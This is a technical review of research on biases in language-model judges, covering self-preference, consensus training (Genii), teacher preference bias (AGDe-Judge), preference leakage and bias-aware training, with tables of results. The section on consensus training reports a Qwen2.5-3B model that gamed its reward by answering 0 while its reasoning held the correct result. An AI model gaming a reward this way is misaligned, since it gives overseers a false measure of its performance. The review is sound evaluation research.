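Training on answers changes how a model writes, so Qwen answers differently after Genii. But the HSPP tests use only answers that the models wrote before training. The trained Qwen therefore judged the untrained Qwen's wrong answers against right answers by the untrained Llama and Gemma. Liu and colleagues did not report a test on the trained models' new answers.

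Suppose a trained judge picks its predecessor's wrong answers in 50% of pairs, down from 65%. If it also picks its own new wrong answers in 50% of comparable pairs, the training has probably reduced the bias. If it picks them in 65%, the judge is as biased as before and has only changed which style it prefers. The published HSPP would be 50% in both cases.

The researchers' other test of bias has the same problem. They measured each model's perplexity on the wrong answers it gave before training. Perplexity rose after training, meaning the old answers had become less predictable to the model, and they interpret this as a weaker preference for its own wrong answers. But we would also expect perplexity to rise if the model now writes differently.

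This could explain why random pairs lowered Qwen's HSPP, since any substantial training may make a model's earlier writing less familiar. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's HSPP rose after training on random pairs. Perplexity also rose more for Gemma than for Qwen, even though HSPP fell by 5 points for Gemma and 15 for Qwen.

If a developer keeps the untrained Qwen as a chatbot and uses the trained version only to grade it, the old answers are the right ones to test, and the published figures measure how often the grader prefers the chatbot's mistakes. But if the trained model both writes and grades, as in the self-improvement methods where self-preference is most worrying, the test should use only its new answers.

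A test on new answers would also need competing answers from models outside the group, because the three models have trained toward the same answers and probably write more alike now.

### Better question answering as an explanation

Genii could also lower HSPP by teaching the judge which answers are correct. In one of the study's examples, the models were asked where the family in the television series *This Is Us* lives. Qwen answered Delaware, Gemma correctly answered Pittsburgh, and the untrained Qwen preferred its own answer. A judge that learned Pittsburgh is correct would reject Delaware whichever model wrote it.

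After training, Qwen chose Gemma's answer. Liu and colleagues credit this to attention to facts, but in the printed part of its explanation, Qwen praises Gemma's broader perspective and never mentions that Delaware is wrong. It's hard to tell from this case what changed the verdict.

Some evidence supports the knowledge explanation. A third of the training queries were factual questions, like those in the HSPP tests, and Liu and colleagues found that models that answered better usually judged better too. Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B also became more accurate on benchmarks of other models' answers, where self-preference has no direct effect.

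Chen and colleagues found higher HSPP in models that answered more questions correctly, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results. But Chen and colleagues compared different models, each on its own set of failed questions, and a strong model fails mainly on hard ones. Liu and colleagues kept the pairs fixed while the judge changed, so learning more facts could only help.

The untrained models may not have had enough self-preference to account for the whole improvement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applied its control with stand-in answers to the same three models. These were the results on two sets of factual questions:

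| Judge | MMLU: average vote for its own wrong answers | MMLU: part specific to its own answers | TruthfulQA: average vote for its own wrong answers | TruthfulQA: part specific to its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points | 37.6% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | −5.9 points | 28.9% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 38.4% | 11.7 points |

Genii lowered Qwen's HSPP by 14.9 points in the mixed group and 30.5 points in the Qwen group. Both drops are larger than the 10 to 12 points of self-preference found with the control. The datasets and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the decline was not a loss of self-preference.

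Liu and colleagues could run the same control with answers they already have. When Qwen and Llama both got a question wrong and Gemma got it right, the researchers could show the judge Llama's wrong answer in place of Qwen's.

The fall in HSPP could also have explanations besides better question answering. Qwen2.5-3B's HSPP fell by half with no gain in average accuracy, which could mean that it now rejects its old answers more often, whether they are right or wrong, or that it calls more ties. The study doesn't report how often the trained models choose their own answers when those answers are right, or how often they call a tie.

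### Consensus as a training target

Consensus corrects a mistake only when the rest of the group doesn't share it. If only one of three models usually opens with a disclaimer, its answers will tend to score lower and training will discourage the habit, but if all three do it, the disclaimer won't lower their scores. Genii may therefore remove preferences that only one judge has and keep those that all the judges share.

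HSPP doesn't detect shared mistakes, because it covers only pairs with exactly one right answer and so leaves out questions that every model in the group gets wrong. Liu and colleagues also show that the three models' written judgments on one sample became more alike after training, which they take as a sign of greater accuracy. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one sample and the models could have converged on a mistake.

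Shared mistakes are common enough to matter. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that all the models in a panel gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 questions. The researchers set two aside and traced the other four to conventions or rules of thumb that the models shared, such as reporting the enthalpy of formation per mole. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), which also compared answers from three small open models by embedding similarity, concludes that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for correctness. Its method uses a few thousand labelled examples to learn when to follow the majority, whereas Genii always follows it.

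Work on mathematical and scientific reasoning suggests what can go wrong when models are trained toward consensus. In one common method, a model answers a question several times and reinforcement learning rewards the most frequent answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that this pushes the probability of the model's likeliest answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that names Australia's capital as Sydney 40% of the time, Canberra 35% and Melbourne 25% would end up always saying Sydney.

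Models can also find ways to agree that have nothing to do with the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that earned full reward by giving 0 as its final answer to two unrelated science problems, even though its written reasoning contained the correct result both times.

Genii is less exposed to this kind of collapse. It scores answers that models from different families wrote before this training, and the models can't influence those scores during training. DPO also limits how far each model moves from its starting point. These protections would weaken if a developer repeated the procedure for several rounds, with later rounds scoring answers from models already trained toward one another.

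A wrong consensus on some questions does not necessarily ruin the training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors across a batch of examples have a shared component. Errors can largely cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions, but a shared component accumulates. For judges, a shared preference for a certain style is therefore more worrying than scattered errors, because it would push the model in the same direction on almost every query. The paper describes when training without labels works as an unsettled question.

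Training toward consensus might also replace self-preference with a preference for the group. *Great Models Think Alike* found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and Genii probably makes the members' mistakes more similar. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence, because shared errors make a consensus among judges look more reliable than it is (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). To test for a group preference, researchers would have to pair the trained models' answers with equally good answers from models outside the group, and check whether each judge favours the other members more than it did before training.

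## Removing a teacher model's preference from a judge's training data

Genii needs no teacher, but many specialised judges learn from one. A strong commercial model is expensive to use as a judge, and its customers can neither inspect nor control it. Developers therefore have it judge a few thousand pairs of answers, then use SFT to teach a small open model to reproduce the verdicts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call the small model a proxy judge. They found that it overrates its teacher's answers, named this teacher preference bias, and tried to remove it. (They are not the team that developed Genii.)

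### How a judge inherits its teacher's preference

When GPT-4 compares its own answer with another model's, a preference for its own answer can affect both the label, which records the winner, and the feedback, in which GPT-4 explains its choice. The student model isn't told who wrote each answer, but it can learn which features tend to win and what reasons GPT-4 gives for rewarding them. If GPT-4's answers win more often than they should, the student learns to reward the features that distinguish them.

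Two popular training sets, AutoJ-pairwise and Preference Collection, contain GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of answers that often include its own. In one AutoJ-pairwise example, GPT-4 compared two fact-checks of a short text about the Earth after humans disappear. It preferred the one that gave two different ratings to the same claim, and praised its detail and citations, although that fact-check cited no source.

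A proxy judge that had learned from such verdicts made a similar mistake. A user asked for two topics for a persuasive essay. One answer suggested gun control and plant-based diets. The other suggested two themes for a classroom debate and listed pros and cons for each. The judge chose the second answer for its vividness and depth of knowledge, and claimed that it followed the request more closely.

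GPT-4's answers may deserve to win most of the time, so Liu and colleagues define the bias as an excess:

$$P(y_{\text{judge}} = y_{\text{teacher}}) \gg P(y_{\text{true}} = y_{\text{teacher}})$$

Here $y_{\text{judge}}$ is the answer the proxy judge picks, $y_{\text{true}}$ is the better answer, and $y_{\text{teacher}}$ is the answer the teacher wrote. If GPT-4's answer is better in 60% of pairs and the judge picks it in 80%, the excess is 20 percentage points.

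### A test with bad answers by GPT-4

To demonstrate the bias, the researchers used pairs of answers from OffsetBias, a 2024 dataset for testing judges. They kept only the pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer and another model wrote the better one. GPT-4's answers were deliberately bad because its prompts gave misleading or off-topic instructions, or told it to include errors or leave things out. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the better answer, so guessing would give 0.5.

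The student was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy on GPT-4's verdicts in the training set and another on GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on the same pairs. They also repeated the training with only the pairs that both teachers had labeled the same way, so that the two copies' training data differed only in the feedback.

| Training set | Teacher | Score with all verdicts | Score with agreed labels only |
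|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.322 | – |
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-3.5 | 0.269 | 0.230 |
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-4 | 0.182 | 0.180 |
| Preference Collection | GPT-3.5 | 0.314 | 0.320 |
| Preference Collection | GPT-4 | 0.253 | 0.247 |

After training on GPT-4's AutoJ-pairwise verdicts, Mistral chose GPT-4's deliberately bad answer in 82% of pairs, but it had already done so in 68% before this training, so most of these mistakes did not come from the teacher. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the teacher is more informative because everything else was the same. The judge scored 8.7 points lower with GPT-4 as its teacher on one training set and 6.1 points lower on the other.

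The two teachers still differed when their labels were identical, which is good evidence that feedback passes on some of the preference. The evidence that labels contribute too is weaker. Liu and colleagues infer this from a smaller gap between the teachers when the labels were identical. The gap did shrink for AutoJ-pairwise, but only because the judge with the GPT-3.5 teacher got worse. For Preference Collection, it grew from 6.1 to 7.3 points.

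Another problem is that GPT-4 wrote every bad answer in the test, so a judge that had learned to like long, detailed answers from any model would also score poorly. To distinguish that from a preference for GPT-4, the researchers would need equally deceptive answers by a different model. They also ran a second test with ordinary answers, in which they took MT-Bench pairs with one answer by GPT-4 and compared the judge's choices with human votes. That test comes closer to measuring the bias as defined, because the human votes show how often GPT-4 deserved to win.

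### The three stages of AGDe-Judge

A developer could avoid GPT-4's preference by using a different teacher, but GPT-4's student was the more accurate judge on five of six standard benchmarks. Liu and colleagues therefore kept GPT-4 as the teacher and added a cheaper assistant model to correct its verdicts. They call the method AGDe-Judge, for assistant-guided debiasing. They tried GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B as assistants in separate runs.

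The first stage filters the labels. The assistant judges all the training pairs, and the researchers take 1,000 on which it agrees with GPT-4. They use these pairs to train another model, Llama 2 7B, with DPO. This model learns to write answers like the winners, so the change in its probabilities can serve as a measure of quality. For each training pair, the researchers compute the implicit reward margin:

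$$t = \log\frac{M_i(r_{\text{win}}\mid q)}{M_{\text{ref}}(r_{\text{win}}\mid q)} - \log\frac{M_i(r_{\text{lose}}\mid q)}{M_{\text{ref}}(r_{\text{lose}}\mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $r_{\text{win}}$ is the answer labeled better, $r_{\text{lose}}$ is the other answer, $M_i$ is the Llama model after DPO, and $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The two terms are the log-ratios from the DPO loss.

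If DPO raised the log-probability of the winning answer from −120 to −114 and lowered that of the losing answer from −100 to −103, the margin would be 6 − (−3) = 9. The researchers keep pairs with a margin above 5, so they would keep this one. If GPT-4 had labelled the other answer as better, the margin would be −9 and they would discard the pair.

The margin depends on the labels that both models agree on, so it can't detect a preference that they share. It also sums changes over all the tokens of an answer, which may make large margins more common for long answers. This would be a problem because the method is meant to stop a judge from rewarding detail for its own sake.

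In the second stage, the assistant rewrites the feedback. It first lists the flaws of both answers, such as irrelevance, factual errors or a failure to address the request, without choosing between the answers. It then writes a new evaluation using this list and GPT-4's feedback. For the essay topics, the list should include that one answer offers debate themes, so that the assistant can weigh this flaw against that answer's extra detail.

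The prompt for the new evaluation also asks the assistant for a final decision. The proxy judge therefore learns from text that the assistant wrote using GPT-4's feedback as one source.

In the third stage, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the filtered and rewritten examples. The printed loss includes a reference model, but this only adds a constant, so the training is ordinary SFT. As in the other experiments with small judges, they trained a low-rank adapter rather than the full weights.

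### Results with two assistants

AGDe-Judge scored 0.391 on the test with GPT-4's bad answers when GPT-3.5 was the assistant, and 0.373 when Qwen was. The table compares these scores with those of simpler methods that use the same two sets of verdicts. The last two columns show the unweighted average accuracy on the six standard benchmarks, each with up to 1,000 examples.

| Training data for Mistral-7B | Bad GPT-4 answers, GPT-3.5 as assistant | Bad GPT-4 answers, Qwen as assistant | Standard accuracy, GPT-3.5 as assistant | Standard accuracy, Qwen as assistant |
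|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4's verdicts | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| The assistant's verdicts | 0.269 | 0.360 | 0.747 | 0.750 |
| Both, without filtering | 0.194 | 0.335 | 0.737 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4's verdicts after filtering | 0.207 | 0.204 | 0.770 | 0.762 |
| Separate judges, weights averaged | 0.293 | 0.340 | 0.761 | 0.768 |
| AGDe-Judge | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.771 | 0.771 |

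The method roughly doubled the score of a judge that learned from GPT-4 alone, without lowering average accuracy. Accuracy rose on five of the six benchmarks with either assistant. Two thirds of the total gain came from Preference-Bench, where accuracy rose from 0.721 to 0.832 or 0.833, depending on the assistant. On Reward-Bench, it fell slightly, from 0.962 to 0.947 or 0.945.

Liu and colleagues write that AGDe-Judge had the best results on most benchmarks. With each assistant, it was best or tied for best on three of the six standard benchmarks. Filtering GPT-4's verdicts or averaging the weights of two judges gave nearly the same average accuracy. The judges sampled one verdict per pair with some randomness, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

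Both scores on the test with bad answers are still below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best version of AGDe-Judge chose GPT-4's deliberately bad answer in 61% of pairs. It made fewer of these mistakes than the untrained Mistral, but it would still be more likely than not to pick a fluent answer to the wrong question.

With Qwen as the assistant, most of the improvement did not depend on the three stages. Training on Qwen's verdicts without GPT-4 gave 0.360, and the full method added only 1.3 points. The full method also raised average accuracy by about two points, which is a better reason to keep using GPT-4. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the method scored 12 points higher than training on GPT-3.5's verdicts, so a change of teacher can't explain that result.

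A judge could also learn to prefer the assistant's answers instead of the teacher's. The researchers checked this for GPT-3.5 on the human-labelled pairs from MT-Bench and report no added preference. They also report that AGDe-Judge reduced the excess preference for GPT-4's answers on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench result matters because a judge could get a perfect score on the other test by always rejecting GPT-4's answers.

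### Which stages mattered

The researchers removed or changed single parts of the method, with GPT-3.5 as the assistant:

| Version | Bad GPT-4 answers | Average standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, threshold 5 | 0.391 | 0.771 |
| Label filtering only | 0.274 | 0.756 |
| Feedback rewriting only | 0.335 | 0.750 |
| Assistant rephrases GPT-4's feedback without a list of flaws | 0.320 | 0.765 |
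| Assistant combines GPT-4's feedback with its own | 0.271 | 0.752 |
| Full method, threshold 0 | 0.277 | 0.744 |
| Full method, threshold 10 | 0.239 | 0.756 |

Rewriting the feedback reduced the bias more than filtering the labels did. This fits the earlier finding that feedback passes on GPT-4's preference even when the labels are the same. The list of flaws also seems to help, since rephrasing GPT-4's feedback without the list scored 7 points lower.

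The threshold results are harder to interpret. With thresholds of 0 and 10, the method scored 0.277 and 0.239, lower than the 0.335 it scored without filtering. Filtering helped at only one of the three thresholds. Liu and colleagues explain that a low threshold leaves too many bad labels in the data and a high one leaves too few examples. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why removing the pairs with a negative margin made the judge worse than keeping them.

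The main results use a threshold of 5, which scored best on this same test. If the researchers chose it for that reason, 0.391 is probably too optimistic, and another developer wouldn't know in advance to use 5. They report this comparison only with GPT-3.5 as the assistant.

A teacher model's feedback can pass on the teacher's own biases, but dropping it and training on labels alone can make a judge less robust to some other biases. In a judge trained with SFT and then GRPO, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when an answer gained an irrelevant feature. The share was higher when the SFT stage used only labels than when it also used a teacher model's reasoning, and it was lowest when that teacher was GPT-4o. The experiment did not measure whether the judge preferred GPT-4o's answers.

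All of the AGDe-Judge results come from one student model and one teacher model. Liu and colleagues published them in November 2025, when GPT-4 was already old, and they leave other teachers, such as Claude and DeepSeek models, as an open question.

### Preference for the judge's own answers

Training a judge not to prefer its teacher's answers does not necessarily stop it from preferring its own. In AGDe-Judge, the teacher was GPT-4 and the judge was Mistral-7B. None of the tests measured how Mistral treated its own answers, so it could have favoured them as much after training as before.

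The two preferences also have different origins. Mistral learned to favour GPT-4's answers from GPT-4's verdicts, so better verdicts can reduce that preference. Its own writing was already predictable to it before it was trained on any verdicts. If familiarity causes self-preference, removing GPT-4's influence leaves that cause in place. To address it, the training pairs would have to include answers by Mistral that correctly lose to better ones, and AGDe-Judge does not add any.

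When a model learns from its own verdicts, the teacher and the judge are the same model, so a preference for the teacher's style is also a preference for the judge's own. A second model that lists flaws might well help in that case, but Liu and colleagues did not try it. For other judges, it is unclear how the two preferences are related. Training on GPT-4's feedback may make a judge write more like GPT-4, and a preference for GPT-4's style would then partly be a preference for the judge's own new style.

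### Training two judges on the same conversations

The post-training experiment in *Beyond the Surface*, in which Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B learned from the same conversations (UltraChat-200k), did measure how models judged their own answers. Of the two conflicting pairs of DBG scores that the paper gives for the developers' Instruct versions, the first probably belongs to the base versions, since Chen and colleagues describe those scores as falling after fine-tuning. On that reading, the results were:

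| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 2.1% |
| After UltraChat-200k | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Developer's Instruct version | 6.1% | 7.6% |

Read this way, the experiment compares each model before and after training, and training on the shared data seems to have reduced self-preference. But training changed the models' answers as well as their judgments. The shared data probably brought the answers closer in quality, which by itself lowers the DBG score of a weak model that mostly guesses. The score could therefore have fallen without any change in bias.

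The scores could also have fallen because the answers were similar in style, and another experiment in the paper supports this. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. When the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B judged each other's answers after a rewrite in an "attractive" style, the smaller model's DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% and the larger one's from 3.3% to 1.4%. The judges' weights stayed the same, so the score can fall without the judge becoming less biased. The researchers conclude that some self-preference remained after both the rewriting and the shared training.

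Sharing post-training data between a judge and the models it grades is impractical as a correction for most purposes, because a developer can choose the data for its own judge but seldom for the other models.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model because of that model's training data, even if the judge itself has not been retrained. If GPT-4o writes the training answers for a new model, the new model picks up some of GPT-4o's style, and GPT-4o, or a model related to it, may then overrate the new model's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage* and treated it as a form of contamination, like the leak of test questions into training data. It is the reverse of teacher preference bias, in which the student is the judge and overrates its teacher's answers.

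The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 requests, and fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from the base versions because the developers' chat versions might already have learned from other models' answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

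On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student lies above the two judges' average for that student, as a fraction of the average:

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{55.1-45.95}{45.95} + \frac{63.2-54.05}{54.05}\right) = 18.4\%$$

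The first term is for GPT-4o's student and the second for Gemini's, to which Gemini gave 63.2% and GPT-4o 44.9%.

The average leakage score across both benchmarks for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both students, so leakage did not always occur even when the teacher was the judge.

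A positive score shows only that two judges disagree in the direction of their own students, which can happen even if just one of them is biased. To find out which judges were biased, Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Compared with the human votes, Gemini showed the strongest bias toward its own students and Llama the weakest, matching the pattern in the scores.

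The effect weakened as the relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers became more distant. These results are for Mistral students and the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, same requests | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, different requests | 22.3% |
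| A model from the judge's own series | 8.9% |
| A model from a later series by the same developer | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after an extra generation. A judge still favoured the new student without exposure to its training data, because the data came from a model that had learned from the judge. In the last row, the judges GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed little preference for students of their successors. This supports the assumption that GPT-3.5, AGDe-Judge's first assistant, was fairly independent even though it came from the same developer as the teacher. However, the result doesn't test GPT-3.5 on GPT-4's own answers.

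The score also depended on how the students were trained. It was 23.6% when they learned from the teachers' answers through SFT, and 5.2% when they learned through DPO from the teachers' choices between other models' answers. The DPO students had first trained on human-written answers and never saw text written by the teacher, so the difference may not be due to the DPO loss. The difference is consistent with the AGDe-Judge results, where GPT-4's written feedback passed on a preference even when its labels matched another model's.

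Judges seemed unable to recognise their students' answers. Given two answers, GPT-4o picked out its own student's in 52.0% of cases, Gemini in 44.2% and Llama in 29.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A small text classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers contained traces of their teachers. Gemini strongly preferred its students even though it couldn't identify them, which is further evidence that a judge can favour familiar writing without identifying its source.

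Li and colleagues then had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers to remove style, format or distinctive wording. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to between 9.0% and 11.2%, whichever feature the rewrite targeted. For Llama and Gemini, removing style or format lowered it from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and removing wording had almost no effect. Any rewrite by a third model probably changes all three features somewhat, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. It does show that much of the preference depends on presentation.

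Leakage increased with the share of a teacher's answers in the training data, and the researchers found no share below which it disappeared. They also found that three Vicuna models trained on GPT-series answers ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. Three related models are only weak evidence that leakage affects published rankings.

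### Attempts to correct preference leakage

Li and colleagues tested five corrections on GPT-4, all of which left its weights unchanged. They used answer pairs with human labels and introduced a measure called Error Bias:

$$\text{Error Bias} = \frac{\text{wrong votes for the target}}{\text{pairs in which the other answer is better}} - \frac{\text{wrong votes against the target}}{\text{pairs in which the target is better}}$$

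If the judge wrongly chooses the target's answer in 40% of the pairs where that answer is worse, and wrongly rejects it in 22% of the pairs where it is better, the Error Bias is 18 points. A judge that had overcorrected would get a negative value, and the test with GPT-4's bad answers could not have detected this overcorrection. A judge that guesses at random would get zero, so Error Bias should be reported with the judge's accuracy.

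| Correction | Error Bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning against bias in the prompt | 18.3 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One bias estimate subtracted from all verdicts | 20.7 |
| Separate bias estimates for different kinds of cases | 7.3 |

Only the last correction, contextual calibration, had a large effect. It estimates the bias from similar held-out examples and adjusts each verdict accordingly. A single estimate of the bias failed, which suggests that GPT-4's bias varied between kinds of cases. Similarly, one steering vector could not correct every verdict by Llama. Calibration doesn't retrain the judge, but it needs held-out examples that resemble the cases being judged.

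These figures may not measure preference leakage. The main text describes pairs in which a related student, such as Vicuna, wrote one of the answers, but the appendix describes pairs of one answer by GPT-4 and one by its student, with GPT-4 as the target. If the appendix is right, the test measured GPT-4's preference for its own answers over its student's, and contextual calibration reduced that self-preference.

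Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid the relation rather than correct the judge. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes a search-ranking setup in which one judge supplies the training labels and another evaluates the trained model. This keeps a model from scoring well just because it has learned the evaluator's preferences. But the paper acknowledges that the two judges may still share pre-training data.

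That setup also included a chain of two models, in which the first learned from the judge's labels and the second learned from the first. Under the independent judge, the second model scored 0.771 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, and the first scored 0.577. The paper proposes that the first model had learned quirks of the labelling judge that the second did not pick up. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the students of students kept most of the preference. Those models learned from whole written answers, whereas the ranking models learned from scores, which may transmit less of a model's style.

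*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) applies the same separation to small models that summarise articles, using judges from outside both the teacher's and the student's model families. The judges compare each summary with the full article, because comparing it with the teacher's summary would reward the student for imitating the teacher.

A developer who can't find an unrelated judge can at least test for the bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI coach for dental hygiene, tests whether a Claude judge favours models that learned from Claude's text. The test flags a bias only if the Claude judge's result differs from a control judge's in the expected direction and a 95% confidence interval excludes zero. To run such a test, the developer must know which model wrote the training data, and most developers of language models do not disclose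 this.

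## Training against other biases, and whether it reaches self-preference

Most training-time debiasing has targeted features other than authorship, such as an answer's length, its confident tone, or a sentence in the prompt claiming that most people prefer it. Researchers can add such a feature and see whether the verdict changes, which makes these experiments easier to control than experiments on self-preference. If a judge favours its own answers partly because they are long, tidy and confident, training it to ignore those qualities should also weaken its self-preference.

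### Flawed answers that look good

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer is the more attractive one. They made some of the worse answers by changing the question. If a user asks how to clean a showerhead, for example, GPT-4 writes a similar request, such as how to replace one, and answers that instead, while a weaker model answers the original question. GPT-4's answer is more polished but addresses the wrong question. For the other pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a deliberately flawed answer. The researchers discarded pairs that two test judges both got right, which left 8,504.

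They added these pairs to 268,000 ordinary ones and trained Llama 3 8B on the mixture. On 80 hand-made trick cases, each shown with its two answers in both orders, the judge picked the better answer 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% after training on the ordinary pairs alone.

Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and they recommend it only as a supplement to other data. Their collection could introduce such a bias about who wrote an answer, because GPT-4 wrote 7,460 of the bad answers and Claude wrote the rest, while the good answers came from a variety of models. A judge could therefore do well by learning to reject GPT-4's style, and the researchers suggest that this may be part of why the training worked. The judge didn't reject GPT-4 outright, since the judge's agreement with human votes rose from 73.7% to 77.9%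 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 wrote some of the answers.

They mention self-preference under an older name, self-enhancement bias, but did not test for it. If a developer used their data to train GPT-4 as a judge, nearly all of GPT-4's own answers in those pairs would be the losing ones.

### Bias-aware training

In a March 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues built training data around 12 specific biases, which do not include self-preference. Seven concern surface features of the answer: length, citations, attractive formatting, assertive tone, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. The others are a claim of majority support, a phrase between the two answers that suggests second thoughts, the order of the answers, and statements of the author's gender or race.

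The researchers started from ordinary pairs of a better and a worse answer. For the surface features and for gender and race, GPT-4o wrote an additional bad answer that had subtle errors and strongly displayed the feature. In one example, the user asked for 2 plus 2 "but spooky". The better answer was 4 in a spooky voice, and GPT-4o's bad answer was that the sum is "undoubtedly" 666. For the remaining biases, they changed the prompt or the order but did not change the answers.

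A feature meant to be superficial can make an answer better. In one example, the user wrote only that they wanted to argue. The original better answer offered a debate and asked for a topic, while GPT-4o's nicely formatted "bad" answer was a useful guide to arguing well. To catch such cases, the researchers had GPT-4o check every example and discarded 11.9%. A Qwen model repeated the check and agreed with GPT-4o in 83.7% of cases. Two doctoral students also examined 100 examples that had passed. They found the intended feature in 87, and in 96 they judged that the original better answer was still better.

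The generative judge, Qwen2.5-7B, first had a short round of SFT on 100 examples per bias, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. It was then trained with GRPO, using four sampled verdicts per prompt and a reward for picking the better answer. The GRPO data contained one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones.

### How often a feature reverses a correct verdict

Zhou and colleagues measure the effect with the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of correct verdicts that become wrong once the feature is present:

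$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly without the feature and wrongly with it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly without the feature}}$$

If a judge is right about 100 pairs and the feature makes it wrong about 27 of them, its BSR is 27%. The benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, has 4,504 human-labelled pairs. For the surface features, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one.

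The untrained Qwen had a BSR of 26.9%. Training with the bias data lowered it to 10.8%, and the same training without that data lowered it to 20.7%, so about 10 points of the 16-point drop are due to the data. Reinforcement learning with GRPO mattered more than SFT. GRPO alone lowered the BSR to 12.7%, while SFT alone lowered it only to 26.4%.

BSR counts only changes from right to wrong, so a judge that decided by coin flip would score 50%. The untrained Qwen changed 886 verdicts from right to wrong when the feature appeared, but it also changed 416 from wrong to right. Some of its BSR therefore came from inconsistency rather than bias.

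Zhou and colleagues trained discriminative judges with a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which compares the better answer with all the worse ones at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the judge's score for the better answer, $s^-$ its score for the original worse answer, and $\tilde{s}_i$ its score for each of the $n$ attractive but flawed answers. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how much a difference in scores affects the loss. Suppose the judge gives the better answer 2.0, the original worse answer 1.0 and one flawed answer 2.4. The loss is then about 1.21, mostly because of the flawed answer. If training lowers that answer's score to 1.0, the loss falls to about 0.24.

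The table shows the main results as percentages. "Hinge" is an older loss that only requires the better answer to lead by a fixed margin. JudgeBench is a general test of judging difficult pairs.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy without feature | Accuracy with feature | BSR | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Qwen2.5-7B | None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 37.1 |
| Generative Qwen2.5-7B | SFT and GRPO, no bias data | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 |
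| Generative Qwen2.5-7B | SFT and GRPO, bias data | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 |
| Discriminative Qwen2.5-7B | Hinge, no bias data | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 60.9 |
| Discriminative Qwen2.5-7B | Hinge, bias data | 75.9 | 77.7 | 14.4 | 63.1 |
| Discriminative Qwen2.5-7B | InfoNCE, no bias data | 74.3 | 58.4 | 30.4 | 62.3 |
| Discriminative Qwen2.5-7B | InfoNCE, bias data | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 58.3 |
| Discriminative Llama 3.1 8B | Hinge, no bias data | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 60.6 |
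| Discriminative Llama 3.1 8B | InfoNCE, bias data | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 56.6 |

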